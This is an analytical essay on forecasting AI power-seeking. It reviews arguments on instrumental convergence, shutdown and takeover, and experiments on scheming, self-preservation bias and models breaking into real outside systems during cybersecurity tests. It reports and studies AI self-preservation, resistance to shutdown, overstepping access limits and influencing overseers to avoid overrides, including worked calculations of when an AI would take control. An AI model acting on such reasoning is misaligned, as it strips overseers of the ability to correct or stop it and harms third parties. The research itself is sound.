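The rule uses only the goal's shape, which is the list of its utilities without the outcomes they belong to. The goal's content is the assignment of those utilities to outcomes. Goals in the same orbit differ only in content, so they all have the same shape. The four goals in the running example have the shape in the last row of the table, so the observer who considers them equally likely is already certain that the AI will boost. Learning which of the four goals the AI has will not change this.

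Knowing the goal's shape is enough to predict the AI's choice in this case because both options treat the four outcomes alike. The AI can boost whichever outcome it likes best or remove whichever it likes least. The shutdown choice does not treat the outcomes alike, since only one option leads to S. There the same observer, equally certain of the goal's shape, can forecast only a probability of 3/4.

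Tarsney also considers a numerical measure of power that might have ranked every position. It takes the highest probability that the AI could give to each possible set of outcomes, then averages these probabilities over all the sets. In the example with four outcomes, this average is 31/48 for both removing and boosting, so the measure rates the two options as equally powerful. However, an AI that is easy to please would prefer one option, and an AI that is hard to please would prefer the other.

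### Absolute and near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks the case for predicting power-seeking is stronger when an AI has a good chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, because the AI can pick its favourite outcome. Suppose that under the alternative, every outcome has some chance of happening whatever the AI does, as on the present hardware. Then every AI that isn't indifferent between all outcomes strictly prefers absolute power. The ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is almost as attractive, since small changes in probability change expected utility only slightly.

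How far this forecast holds depends on what the AI would give up by trying for absolute power. Suppose we set the worst outcome for each goal at 0 and the best at 1. If an attempt succeeds with probability q, and success leads to the AI's best outcome and failure to its worst, then trying is worth q. The AI will try if q is higher than the value of its present position. With the present hardware, that value is 0.4 for an AI that wants one of the four outcomes, and 0.8 for an AI that is content with any of three. If q is 0.5, only the first AI will try. No goal gives the present hardware a value above 0.8, so if q is higher than that, the forecast that the AI will try holds for every goal still possible.

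The forecast fails for any AI that can already get what it wants. It is also much weaker in a world like ours, where, as Tarsney notes, even the most powerful people have no hope of absolute power. Pursuing power usually carries great risks and closes off some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. When q is low, the observer has to know how well off the AI would be if it did not seek power, which depends on its goal.

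An agent can also seek absolute power without taking power from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza, each of whom would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. Agents become rivals for power when they want different things and won't give way to each other.

An AI might also have an intrinsic aversion to seeking power. Tarsney accepts that if this aversion can be arbitrarily strong, no observer can be certain that every AI would choose the more powerful position. He suggests that an observer who knows nothing about an AI's basic preferences should think it as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so the AI may still be more likely to choose the more powerful position. This reply no longer applies if the observer learns that developers successfully trained the AI to be averse to seizing power, because she then has no reason to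 think attraction and aversion equally likely.

### Incentives said to be independent of the goal

Some recent papers claim to find incentives that apply to nearly every goal. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) argues that a misaligned AI will seek to avoid shutdown for "almost any reward function". In his model, the AI earns a reward r at each step while it runs, and humans shut it down with probability p per step. The AI can instead give up a one-time amount of reward C to take control, which always succeeds and permanently removes the risk of shutdown. With a discount rate of 0.99 and p at 1%, cooperating is worth about 50.25r and taking control is worth 99r − C, so the AI takes control if C is less than about 48.75r.

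Much of this result follows from the model's assumptions. Every misaligned AI is assumed to earn a steady positive reward while running and nothing after shutdown, which excludes an AI that has finished its task or prefers to be off. Saklakov puts goals that penalise taking control in a separate "aligned" class, where the forecast reverses. He also describes the goals that favour termination as a minority with probability zero, but this is not true of the running example, where independent uniform rewards for the four end states make S the best of them a quarter of the time.

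*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious about predicting that an AI will try to keep operating. It points out that the AI's task may be complete, another system may take over, or its goal may favour authorised interruption. Even an AI that prefers to continue will not resist shutdown unless it can do something that could affect the interruption.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that people's power to override an AI imposes a "goal-independent" loss on it. If the AI expects an override with probability v, and an override would on average deprive it of an amount L of what it wants, its expected loss is v × L. For example, if v is 0.2 and L is 0.5, the expected loss is 0.1, and the AI would be better off with a lower v.

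This conclusion holds for every goal that meets the conditions, which Clark says make the claim "nearly analytic", or close to true by definition. The goal must require the AI to keep operating for some time, and it must not itself require that people exist and are well. The AI must also expect no benefit from being overridden. If it thinks its overseers would catch mistakes that it would otherwise make, L can be negative, and it then has reason to want oversight. An observer's confidence that a particular AI has this incentive therefore can't exceed her confidence that it either meets the conditions or has the incentive for some other reason. Clark also grants that knowing the direction of the incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what the AI will do, because every way of reducing the chance of an override may lose the AI more than it gains.

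On Clark's analysis, an observer who learns that an AI's goal requires people to flourish can conclude that the AI has no reason to get rid of humanity. But the AI might still gain by making an override less likely, for instance by influencing the few people who could order one. Clark thinks this incentive can remain if the overseers sometimes intervene for reasons unrelated to people's welfare, such as legal liability, and if the AI's idea of welfare does not include people's informed control over their own future.

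A theorem that Elliott Thornley published in 2024 supports a different forecast about interference. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes it with an AI that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose these acts give the button a 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 chance of being pressed. Let U be what the AI expects if nobody presses it and P what it expects if somebody does. Each act is worth

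U − (chance of pressing) × (U − P).

If U is higher, the AI does best to prevent the button from being pressed, and if P is higher, it does best to get the button pressed. Leaving the button alone can be best only if U and P are equal. Learning the goal can therefore reverse the forecast that the AI will prevent shutdown, but not the forecast that it will interfere with the button somehow.

The theorem assumes, among other things, that the AI cares only about the results of the three acts, not which act it performs. Thorstad notes that some natural replies reject this assumption. An AI with a strong enough dislike of tampering with the button would leave it alone even if it much preferred to keep running.

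## Forecasting from a known goal

An observer who knows an AI's goal can work out how well each of the AI's plans would serve that goal and predict that the AI will choose the best one. She doesn't need a prediction of power-seeking that holds for every goal an AI might have, and few do. Calculating POWER doesn't make her task easier, because when she is certain of the goal, POWER is just the normalised optimal value of that goal. In practice, she can compare the best plan that starts with seeking power with the best plan that doesn't. For each plan, she needs to know how likely it is to succeed, how long it takes, what the AI must give up to carry it out and what happens if it fails.

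### Power that is useful but not worth seeking

Gallow notes that when people say an AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources, they may mean only that the resources would help it, which doesn't show that it will try to get them. Gallow himself would have to spend time trying to become a billionaire, and he would probably fail. If his chance of success is one in a thousand, trying makes sense only if the fortune is worth more than a thousand times what he gives up by trying.

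One reply is that gaining power would have far smaller drawbacks for a superintelligent AI than for people. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply already makes a claim about the AI's desires. This is a good answer to someone who admits to knowing nothing about the goal, but an observer who knows the goal can check the claim. If the AI cares only about how many paperclips exist, the only drawback of spending an hour gaining power is losing the paperclips it could have made in that hour.

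Even Gallow's milk-delivering AI, for which every delay is bad, would make some preparations. Spending five minutes looking for the car keys is worthwhile if driving saves twenty. An observer who knows this goal should expect the AI to seek resources that save more time than they take to get, and to ignore the rest.

The two sides also disagree about an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. Bostrom argues that in many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate threats to itself. It might cooperate with people for as long as that produced the most digits, and destroy them once it expected that to produce more. Gallow objects that it might prefer to keep calculating.

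Either could be right, because "calculate pi" doesn't specify how the AI values the digits. Suppose it calculates one digit per step and could spend ten steps building a computer that is twice as fast. If it values every digit equally and will run for 100 steps, building the computer first gives it 180 digits instead of 100. If it will run for fewer than 20 steps, it gets more digits by starting at once. But if it values each step it spends calculating, regardless of how many digits that step produces, the faster computer is worthless to it however long it runs. It would still have a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't calculate while it is off.

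In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions Bostrom's more general claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. He argues that two leading philosophical accounts of what it means to promote a goal both fail to support this claim. An observer who knows the AI's goal can compare what the AI would achieve with and without the resources, so she doesn't need a general account.

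### How patience and prospects change the choice

Suppose an AI wants to succeed once at some task. Success is worth 1 to it and nothing else has any value. If it acts now, it succeeds with probability 0.90. If it first spends five steps gathering resources, the probability rises to 0.99, but success comes five steps later. With a discount rate of γ per step, the plans are worth

act now: 0.90

gather first: 0.99 × γ⁵.

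If γ is 0.99, gathering first is worth about 0.94, so the AI gathers. If γ is 0.97, gathering first is worth only about 0.85, so the AI acts now. The plans are equally good when γ⁵ equals 0.90/0.99, which makes γ about 0.981.

The AI has the same goal in both cases, so an observer can know the goal and still be unsure what the AI will do. If she thinks every discount rate between 0.97 and 0.99 is equally likely, she will put the chance that it gathers resources at about 44%.

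She also needs to know the AI's chances of success. If acting now would succeed with probability 0.95, an AI with a discount rate of 0.99 would no longer gather resources first. The same is true if gathering carries a 5% risk that someone will catch the AI and stop it for good. Even an AI that doesn't discount the future would act now if that risk were above 1/11, or about 9%. The probabilities that matter are the AI's own estimates, so an AI that wrongly believes it has a 96% chance of success now won't gather resources either.

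Patience can strengthen an agent's incentive to manipulate its shutdown button, but developers can't simply make AIs impatient, because patience often helps make them useful. *The Law of Stop* (2026) draws attention to this tradeoff in Thornley's shutdown theorems.

Discounting the future does not always stop an AI from seeking power, either. It makes resources gained in the far future worth almost nothing to the AI now, but Bostrom points out that it also shrinks the present weight of the effort needed to gain them. If launching a self-replicating space probe is worthwhile today, launching a similar one in a hundred million years may be equally worthwhile then. In the delay example, discounting makes gathering less attractive because the result comes five steps after the effort, and that delay would matter just as much if the AI made the choice later.

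### What else the observer may learn

The table shows how other facts about the AI change the lowest discount rate at which it gathers resources first. Each row adds one fact to the delay example.

| What the observer learns | The AI gathers first if its discount rate is above |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.981 |
| The AI wants as many successes as possible, and with the resources it could have 100 at once instead of one | 0.39 |
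| Success counts only if it comes within four steps | No rate is high enough |
| Gathering breaks a rule, which the AI counts as an immediate loss of 0.05 | 0.992 |
| Gathering harms people, which the AI counts as an immediate loss of 0.2 | No rate is high enough |

The scale of the goal favours gathering resources far more than any other factor does. An AI that wants as many successes as possible will gather resources even if it is very impatient. The AI in the first row has a satiable goal, so beyond some point it gains nothing or almost nothing from more of what it wants.

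A satiable goal can still make an AI seek resources without limit. Bostrom imagines an AI that only wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that there really are 32. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the AI will continue as long as it has nothing better to do. If it is already 99.9% sure of success, further checks can add at most 0.1 percentage points, so it would stop if it saw even a 1% risk that its operators would react by destroying the paperclips. When a goal is this close to fully satisfied, the forecast depends almost entirely on what the AI could lose by seeking power.

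Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Such an AI would choose a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100. If it turned out to have a goal its developers did not intend, they might be able to pay it not to rebel, because it would prefer a modest payment it would probably receive over a small chance of a fortune. The paper adds that the AI's final goal could be anything, even making paperclips, as long as the value it places on resources levels off as they grow.

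An AI's choice also depends on how quickly the value of additional resources levels off. Suppose an AI values resources at their square root. In Forethought's example, it would take a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100, because the square root of 40 is about 6.3 and half the square root of 100 is 5. But if it could either accept a payment of 1 unit of resources or rebel for a 10% chance of 1,000 units, it would rebel, because the payment is worth 1 to it and the gamble is worth about 3.2. If instead no amount of resources could be worth more than twice the payment, rebelling would be worth at most 0.2 and the AI would take the payment. So an observer who has seen an AI turn down small gambles can't yet conclude that it would turn down a large one.

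An AI may also have many preferences, and one insatiable preference can be enough to keep it seeking resources. *Can the AI be satisfied*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares this to a person who needs only so much oxygen but would go on improving the world for as long as it was easy, so their preferences as a whole are insatiable. This argument is strong when the AI can seek resources without putting anything else at risk. Otherwise, the strength of the insatiable preference matters too. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that unintended preferences that take few resources to satisfy are not dangerous in themselves, but become dangerous if the AI can best satisfy them by evading its developers' control. The forecast therefore also depends on what the developers offer the AI.

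Even if we know that an AI's goal concerns only a small place, we can't rule out that it will seek power elsewhere. Bostrom argues that an AI that cared only about its home planet could still use resources from the rest of the universe, for example to power computers that plan how best to use the planet, or to build defences that protect it. This depends on the AI being able to get distant resources with little effort, which he expects once it can build probes that copy themselves.

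### How far ahead the AI looks

An AI needs enough time both to gain power and to use it. Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, gives the example of an AI that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes. More computing power would help, but the AI might not have time to get it by hacking into other computers. He thinks many tasks people want AIs to do are too short to encourage large-scale power-seeking, and he sees no strong commercial argument for AIs with unlimited time horizons. But some useful tasks take years, such as helping a company grow or managing someone's retirement savings.

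Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, note that an AI whose goal is to fetch coffee needs to survive only until it has fetched the coffee. They are more concerned about broadly scoped goals, which apply over long periods, at large scales, across many tasks or in unprecedented situations. Such goals give an AI reason to seek power for correspondingly long periods.

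Ngo and colleagues expect advanced AIs to learn some goals of this kind, even if developers train them on narrower tasks. They give the example of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, which also followed instructions in French. Similarly, a more advanced AI might learn a goal of following instructions that extends to much longer tasks than those it was trained on. They add that "follow instructions" may be simpler for a neural network to represent than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". The French example shows that training can teach something broader than the training tasks, but a system can follow instructions in a new language without caring about the distant future.

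Carlsmith agrees that an AI could end up with a longer time horizon than its developers intended. For example, it might think that being harmless includes minimising harm in the distant future. So an observer who knows that the AI's task ends in ten minutes still has to ask whether the AI cares about anything after that.

### Constraints and competing values

A constraint on means, such as a rule against lying, stops an AI from seeking power only if it rules out every way of doing so that the AI would find worthwhile. Ngo and colleagues describe an AI that wants both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, and it can invent many ways to make money, some of those ways will probably be honest by its standard but not by ours.

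Even a good constraint can be unreliable if an AI has many routes to power. Suppose there are 50 routes, and the constraint has a 99% chance of blocking each one. If these chances are independent, there is about a 39% chance that at least one route stays open. But the gaps in a constraint needn't be independent, and a broad rule can block many routes at once. Carlsmith thinks the problem may not be so hard in practice if developers have good control over an AI's inhibitions. They could give it rules against lying, manipulation, hacking, and anything else that people would disapprove of at the time.

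Competing values affect the forecast more directly, because the AI weighs them against what it would gain from power. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad extends the point of his bank-robbery example to shutdown, arguing that staying in operation may help with one of an AI's final goals but not with all of them taken together. To predict what the AI will do, an observer has to know its goals and how much weight each has. An observer who knows only that an AI wants to calculate pi may not know about the values that would make it accept shutdown.

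### Weighing the gains against the costs

According to Carlsmith, an AI would seek power in harmful ways that people did not intend only if it makes plans, considers plans that involve seeking power, and carries out the plans it chooses. It must also care about the results of its actions far enough ahead for power to be useful, and judge its best power-seeking option to be better than its best alternative.

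He illustrates the last condition with an employee who is thinking of hacking into her company's payment system to steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but she would have to go into hiding afterwards. She might be happy with her job, be unwilling to lie and steal, or be afraid of getting caught. To turn this into a forecast, set the value of her present life at 0. Suppose that a life in hiding with the money is worth 10 to her, that failure is worth −8, and that breaking her moral rules costs her 3 whether or not she succeeds. If q is the probability of success, stealing is worth

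10q − 8(1 − q) − 3 = 18q − 11.

With an even chance of success, this comes to −2, so she keeps working; she would steal only if q were above about 0.61. If she had no scruples, it would come to 1 and she would steal even at those odds. The company could therefore prevent the theft by improving its security or making her job more attractive, without changing what she wants.

Carlsmith thinks that traditional arguments about AI takeover leave out much of this calculation because they assume that an AI could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such an AI would have little reason to fear failure, and if it disliked one route to power, it could probably find another. Even a small benefit from taking over would then justify the attempt, so an AI that only wants to make a paperclip could end up seeking control of the world.

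He finds it disturbingly plausible that a superintelligent AI could have this much power, especially if AI capabilities advance very quickly. But he doesn't assume it, because other capable AIs would probably already exist, and developers could use some of them to improve security and monitor the new system. He expects AI development to produce systems that plan and care about long-term results, or something close to that. He is less sure that these systems will find it worthwhile to seek power, and admits that some of his earlier work was too vague on this point.

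### Where the two sides disagree

Thorstad separates three claims that arguments for power-seeking often conflate. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain means, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* adds that these agents are likely to pursue them to such a degree that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

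In the delay example, some of the three claims can be true while others are false. The resources would help the AI however patient it is, but it will try to get them only if its discount rate is above about 0.981. To want much more than that, it must be even more patient. If another 50 steps of gathering would raise its chance of success from 0.99 to 0.999, it will continue only if its discount rate is above about 0.9998. The example doesn't imply that people would lose anything if the AI kept gathering.

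Ngo and colleagues argue that an AI whose goals conflict with ours may find it hard to stop at a modest amount of power. Many kinds of power, such as military power, are zero-sum, so the AI can gain them only if people lose them. People would also probably use their own power to shut down or correct the AI, which gives it a reason to take that power away. On this view, an AI might try to disempower humanity just to protect a goal that needs few resources.

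Thorstad accepts that training may give AIs goals people don't want them to have, but he doesn't think this is enough for catastrophe. An AI that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it would hardly disempower humanity as a result. He describes two ways an AI could be misaligned enough to do that. It could give far too little weight to the harm, or it could value some other goal so much that an achievable amount of success would outweigh the harm.

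In numbers, let G be what the AI would gain from disempowering humanity, H the size of the harm, and w the weight it gives to each unit of harm. Leaving aside the risk of failure, the AI does it if

G > w × H.

Suppose w × H is 1,000. If each extra planet's resources are worth 1 to the AI, it would disempower humanity to gain 2,000 planets. If its goal is satiable, so that no amount of resources is worth more than 900 to it, it would not disempower humanity for any number of planets.

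Thorstad expects capable AIs to give enough weight to harm, partly because language models already show a good understanding of morality. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer about an imaginary situation is weak evidence of how it would act in a real one. Ngo and colleagues also argue that an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too, because training favours goals that lead to high reward, whether or not its developers intended them. They think an AI might learn good goals alongside bad ones, and that the good goals might prevent serious harm, but they don't trust this to hold if the AI is very good at finding loopholes.

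Both sides could accept all the calculations above, since they disagree mainly about what AIs will value and how easily AIs could gain power. Observing an AI's ordinary behaviour may not settle the disagreement. If the AI refuses to harm people for a gain of 10, the observer learns that it counts the harm as a loss of at least 10, but doesn't learn whether it would do the same harm for a gain of 2,000.

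## Evidence from experiments that fix or vary the goal

Researchers can learn more about an AI by testing it in situations that rarely arise in ordinary use. In most recent experiments, the AI is a language model working as an agent. It reads a prompt, runs commands or uses other software, reads the results and decides what to do next. The experimenters write a goal into the prompt and watch whether the model gathers resources, avoids shutdown or does more than its task allows.

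A model may not pursue the goal assigned in its prompt. Suppose a prompt asks a model to finish a computing job using only its own account. The model's operative goal, the one it actually pursues, might instead be to finish the job by any means. Both goals favour the same actions as long as the model's own account is sufficient, so good behaviour leaves both possible (as with training-compatible goals). After reading the prompt, an observer might have a credence of 0.9 in the assigned goal and 0.1 in the other, and seeing the model finish a thousand jobs with its own account wouldn't change these figures. If the account then runs out, she would forecast a 0.1 probability that the model will use someone else's. Reading the prompt has narrowed her credence a great deal but hasn't given her a point credence. She learns most from experiments in which the remaining goals favour different actions.

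### Adding or changing the goal

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 400 scenarios, with and without a long-term goal in the prompt. In each scenario, the model had a harmless short task and access to files and software. The paper measured how often models schemed, which it defines as covertly pursuing a misaligned goal. With only the short task, models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. Adding a long-term goal raised the rate to 81% for Qwen3-8B, 79% for Qwen3-32B, 76% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 74% for OpenAI's o1. Warning a model about the consequences of failure, without giving it a long-term goal, raised the rate by only 2 to 8.5 percentage points.

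These results are little evidence about whether most goals lead to power-seeking, because the added goals were themselves things like self-preservation, self-improvement and influence. In the running example, this would be like giving the AI the goal of staying on, instead of giving it A, B or C and seeing whether it stays on. A better test of Bostrom's thesis would give the AI unrelated goals and check whether the same means appeared under each.

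The absolute rates are also probably too high. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it when given a long-term goal and a hint. Measured against human annotators, their AI judge had 83% accuracy, 83% precision and missed no scheming, which is possible only if it flagged every run that the annotators considered harmless. The difference between the two conditions is more trustworthy, though the judge also read the prompts, and a stated goal of self-preservation may have influenced its verdicts.

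In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues asked models whether a company should replace its current AI system with one that scored slightly better on standard tests. Each model answered twice from the same facts, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. A model's self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which it recommended keeping the current system when it played that system, but recommended replacing that system when it played the replacement.

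Across 23 models and 1,000 scenarios, the rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast that doesn't reason before answering. It was above 40% for 13 of the models. A model that answered by coin toss would have a rate of 25%, but it would also show the opposite pattern 25% of the time. That pattern was extremely rare, so the results are not just noise.

The experimenters then added sentences to the prompt for two versions of Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons at length before answering.

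| Addition to the prompt | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The new system is a further-trained version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| Put the company's interests above your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Stating the goal more clearly lowered the rate, but not always to near zero. Migliarini and colleagues think the remaining 32.1% reflects a robust objective that competes with instructions. But a model role-playing a product that defends itself could give the same answers without having a goal of surviving. Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of 3.5% may reflect deference more than good judgment, because in a separate test with real product comparisons it accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with weaker scores.

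### Keeping the task and changing the options

In the delay example, whether an AI with a fixed goal gathered resources depended on how well it could do without them. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested something similar with seven office-like computing tasks. In one, the model had to save the results of a long computation before a cost-control system ended it. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or interfering with shutdown controls. Each also had eight versions, which differed in factors such as whether the rules allowed the shortcut, whether it was useful and whether the official procedure could succeed.

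Ten models attempted every version three times, making 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). About two thirds of these cases came from two Gemini models, and 85% came from three of the seven tasks. When the official procedure could not succeed, the rate was 15.7 percentage points higher than in the ordinary version, or about 33 more cases in 210 runs. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

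An agent that compares plans would respond this way. If the official procedure works, making success more valuable gives the agent no reason to abandon it. If the procedure can't work, the only alternative to the shortcut is giving up. Even then, the models did not take the shortcut in most runs, so most of them were apparently not acting only to finish the task.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, also found low rates of power-seeking. They gave seven models 2,800 tasks as administrators of a simulated computer system, under four conditions. In some, the prompt warned the model that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. They counted an action as power-seeking if it gained resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task needed. After correcting for the AI judge's errors, they found a rate between 0 and about 5% for each model.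 The judge detected power-seeking every time they explicitly prompted models to seek power, so the low rates are unlikely to be due to missed obvious cases, though the judge could still miss subtle ones. Models exploited loopholes in their tasks or resisted changes to their goals more often than they sought power.

Older experiments with more dramatic settings often found much more power-seeking. Anthropic's 2025 experiments on "agentic misalignment" placed models in fictional companies, where some models used extortion or leaked information. In a simulated world with scarce energy, described in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked another agent to take its energy in 83.3% of trials. The rate fell to 16.7% when the prompt presented the situation as a game. The published averages and spreads imply only six trials per condition, so the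 number of attacks fell from five to one. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked under either prompt.

### Overreach on a known task

In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The assessment describes seven test runs in which four models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Their assigned exercise was to retrieve secret information from a practice target. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

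The overreach surprised even people who knew the assigned task. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misconduct this severe. But its investigators found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to hide their actions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit after making its own target unreachable, but another configuration error had disabled the quit command. The model tried to quit seven more times during the run. It also broke into a third party's system while looking for its target. An observer who expected power-seeking only from an AI that wanted to keep running would not have predicted this case.

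In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had attributed the models' attacks on real targets to a belief that the targets were simulated. The later assessment found that explanation too generous, especially for Claude Mythos 5. When investigators showed separate copies of this model each result from the incident in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

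The investigators also returned to particular points in the runs, edited what the model had in front of it and let it continue.

| Model | What the investigators added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Indirect evidence that the systems were real | No significant change |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | Never used the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of runs |
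| Claude Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's limits just before its next action | Stopped in 90% of runs, compared with 0% without the reminder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Acted against the real company in 23% of runs instead of 69% |
| An internal research model | Permission to quit if the task had become impossible, added at the point where its target went offline | Quit in every run within four turns |

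These edits changed the facts available to the model, the basis for assuming it had permission to act, or its other options, but the information it had to retrieve stayed the same. Forecasters have reason for caution, because whether the internal research model overreached depended partly on whether giving up was an acceptable option.

Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits, and ran it 150 times. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. The assigned task can't explain these differences, because it was the same for every model. The rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, since an automated auditor was trying to provoke misconduct. In every harmful run, the model also described its surroundings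 as fake in some way, which was correct because the replication was simulated.

### Explaining a surprising result

When a model with an assigned goal does something an observer didn't expect, it may be pursuing a different goal, it may be pursuing the assigned goal through a plan the observer misjudged, or it may have no stable goal. Follow-up experiments that change the prompt or the available options can help distinguish these explanations, because they predict different responses to such changes.

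A misjudged plan seems to explain much of one well-known case of shutdown resistance. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in a test designed by Palisade Research. The model's reasoning suggested that it avoided shutdown to finish what it took to be its main task. When the researchers stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Some researchers distinguish this narrow instrumental behaviour, which comes from a particular task, from a general tendency toward self-preservation that training might produce. The DeepMind result gives little evidence of a general tendency but can't rule one out, because a model with such a tendency might still obey a clear instruction.

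If a model acts on a goal other than the one it was assigned, its unexpected behaviour should persist when the instructions are clear and the task gives no reason for it. The standard version of Qwen3-30B partly fits, since it often favoured itself even when told to accept replacement. Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, which would be something like a goal of their own, or might just be reproducing patterns in human writing.

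Some of Claude Mythos 5's behaviour is hard to attribute to any stable goal. The reminder of the task's limits stopped it in 90% of runs when it came just before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after reading it. An agent with a fixed goal and a good memory would not so quickly become less willing to obey the same instruction. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already begun it. The change in GPT-4o's behaviour when the prompt mentioned a game is weaker evidence of instability, because an agent with a stable goal might care less about an attack in a game.

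If an observer misjudged the best plan, she can keep the probabilities she assigned to possible goals and correct her list of options or her estimates of how well they work. If the model was pursuing a different goal from the one she assumed, she should assign more probability to goals that fit the new behaviour. If the model has no stable goal, calculating the best plan won't help much, and she would do better to record how often similar models overreach in similar situations.

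Many tests cannot separate these explanations because they score only the behaviour. For example, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) has an AI judge rate whether a response shows unintended intermediate goals "in service of achieving its assigned goal", so the judge has to infer that purpose from the response. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues instead record only whether the model took the shortcut, and compare versions in which the shortcut is permitted and useful with versions in which it is permitted but useless. If a model takes the shortcut equally often in both, the shortcut's usefulness is probably not the reason.

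It is also unclear how far these test results apply to real use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. The Anthropic incidents affected real systems, but they were rare. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe, though many of the transcripts came from settings that gave no opportunity for such incidents.

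### Helping a person whose goal is unknown

An AI that assists a person may have to choose its actions without knowing the person's goal, much as an observer has to predict an AI's actions without knowing the AI's goal. The assistant can infer the person's goal and act on its best guess, or it can increase their general ability to get whatever they want. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches, measuring general ability by empowerment, which is based on how many different states someone can reach.

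In the simulation, blocks trapped a person on a grid, and an assistant could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. The table gives the results of 100 trials in which the person started in the centre. The average number of steps excludes failed trials.

| How the assistant chose | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
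| Inferred the goal from two candidates, neither correct | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treated every space on the grid as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increased the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Inferring the person's goal was faster than increasing empowerment, and just as reliable, when the list of candidate goals was short and included the right one. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes put a block on the person's actual goal. The person then waited next to it, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal, so it never corrected the mistake. An assistant that increased empowerment didn't need a list of goals, but it took nearly twice as long as successful inference from a correct list.

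We can use these figures to estimate how reliable inference has to be. Suppose success is worth 1, discounted by γ for each step, and treat the average times as exact. If inference succeeds with probability p, it is better than increasing empowerment when

p × γ²·⁵⁷ > γ⁴·⁸.

With a discount rate of 0.9, p must be above about 0.79, and with a rate of 0.99, above about 0.98. A patient person should therefore prefer the assistant that increases empowerment unless goal inference almost always succeeds.

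Du and colleagues also tested their idea on 20 people playing a game in which they had to land a spacecraft at a marked site. An assistant shared the controls but could not see the site. Each person played 50 rounds with an assistant trained partly to increase the player's control, and 50 with one trained only on successful landings, which could at best learn to guess the site from the player's actions. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the first assistant and 17% with the second. The experimenters estimated empowerment roughly, from how varied the craft's future positions could be. When they gave this estimate too much weight, the assistant overrode the player and hovered, which kept the craft easy to move but stopped the player from landing.

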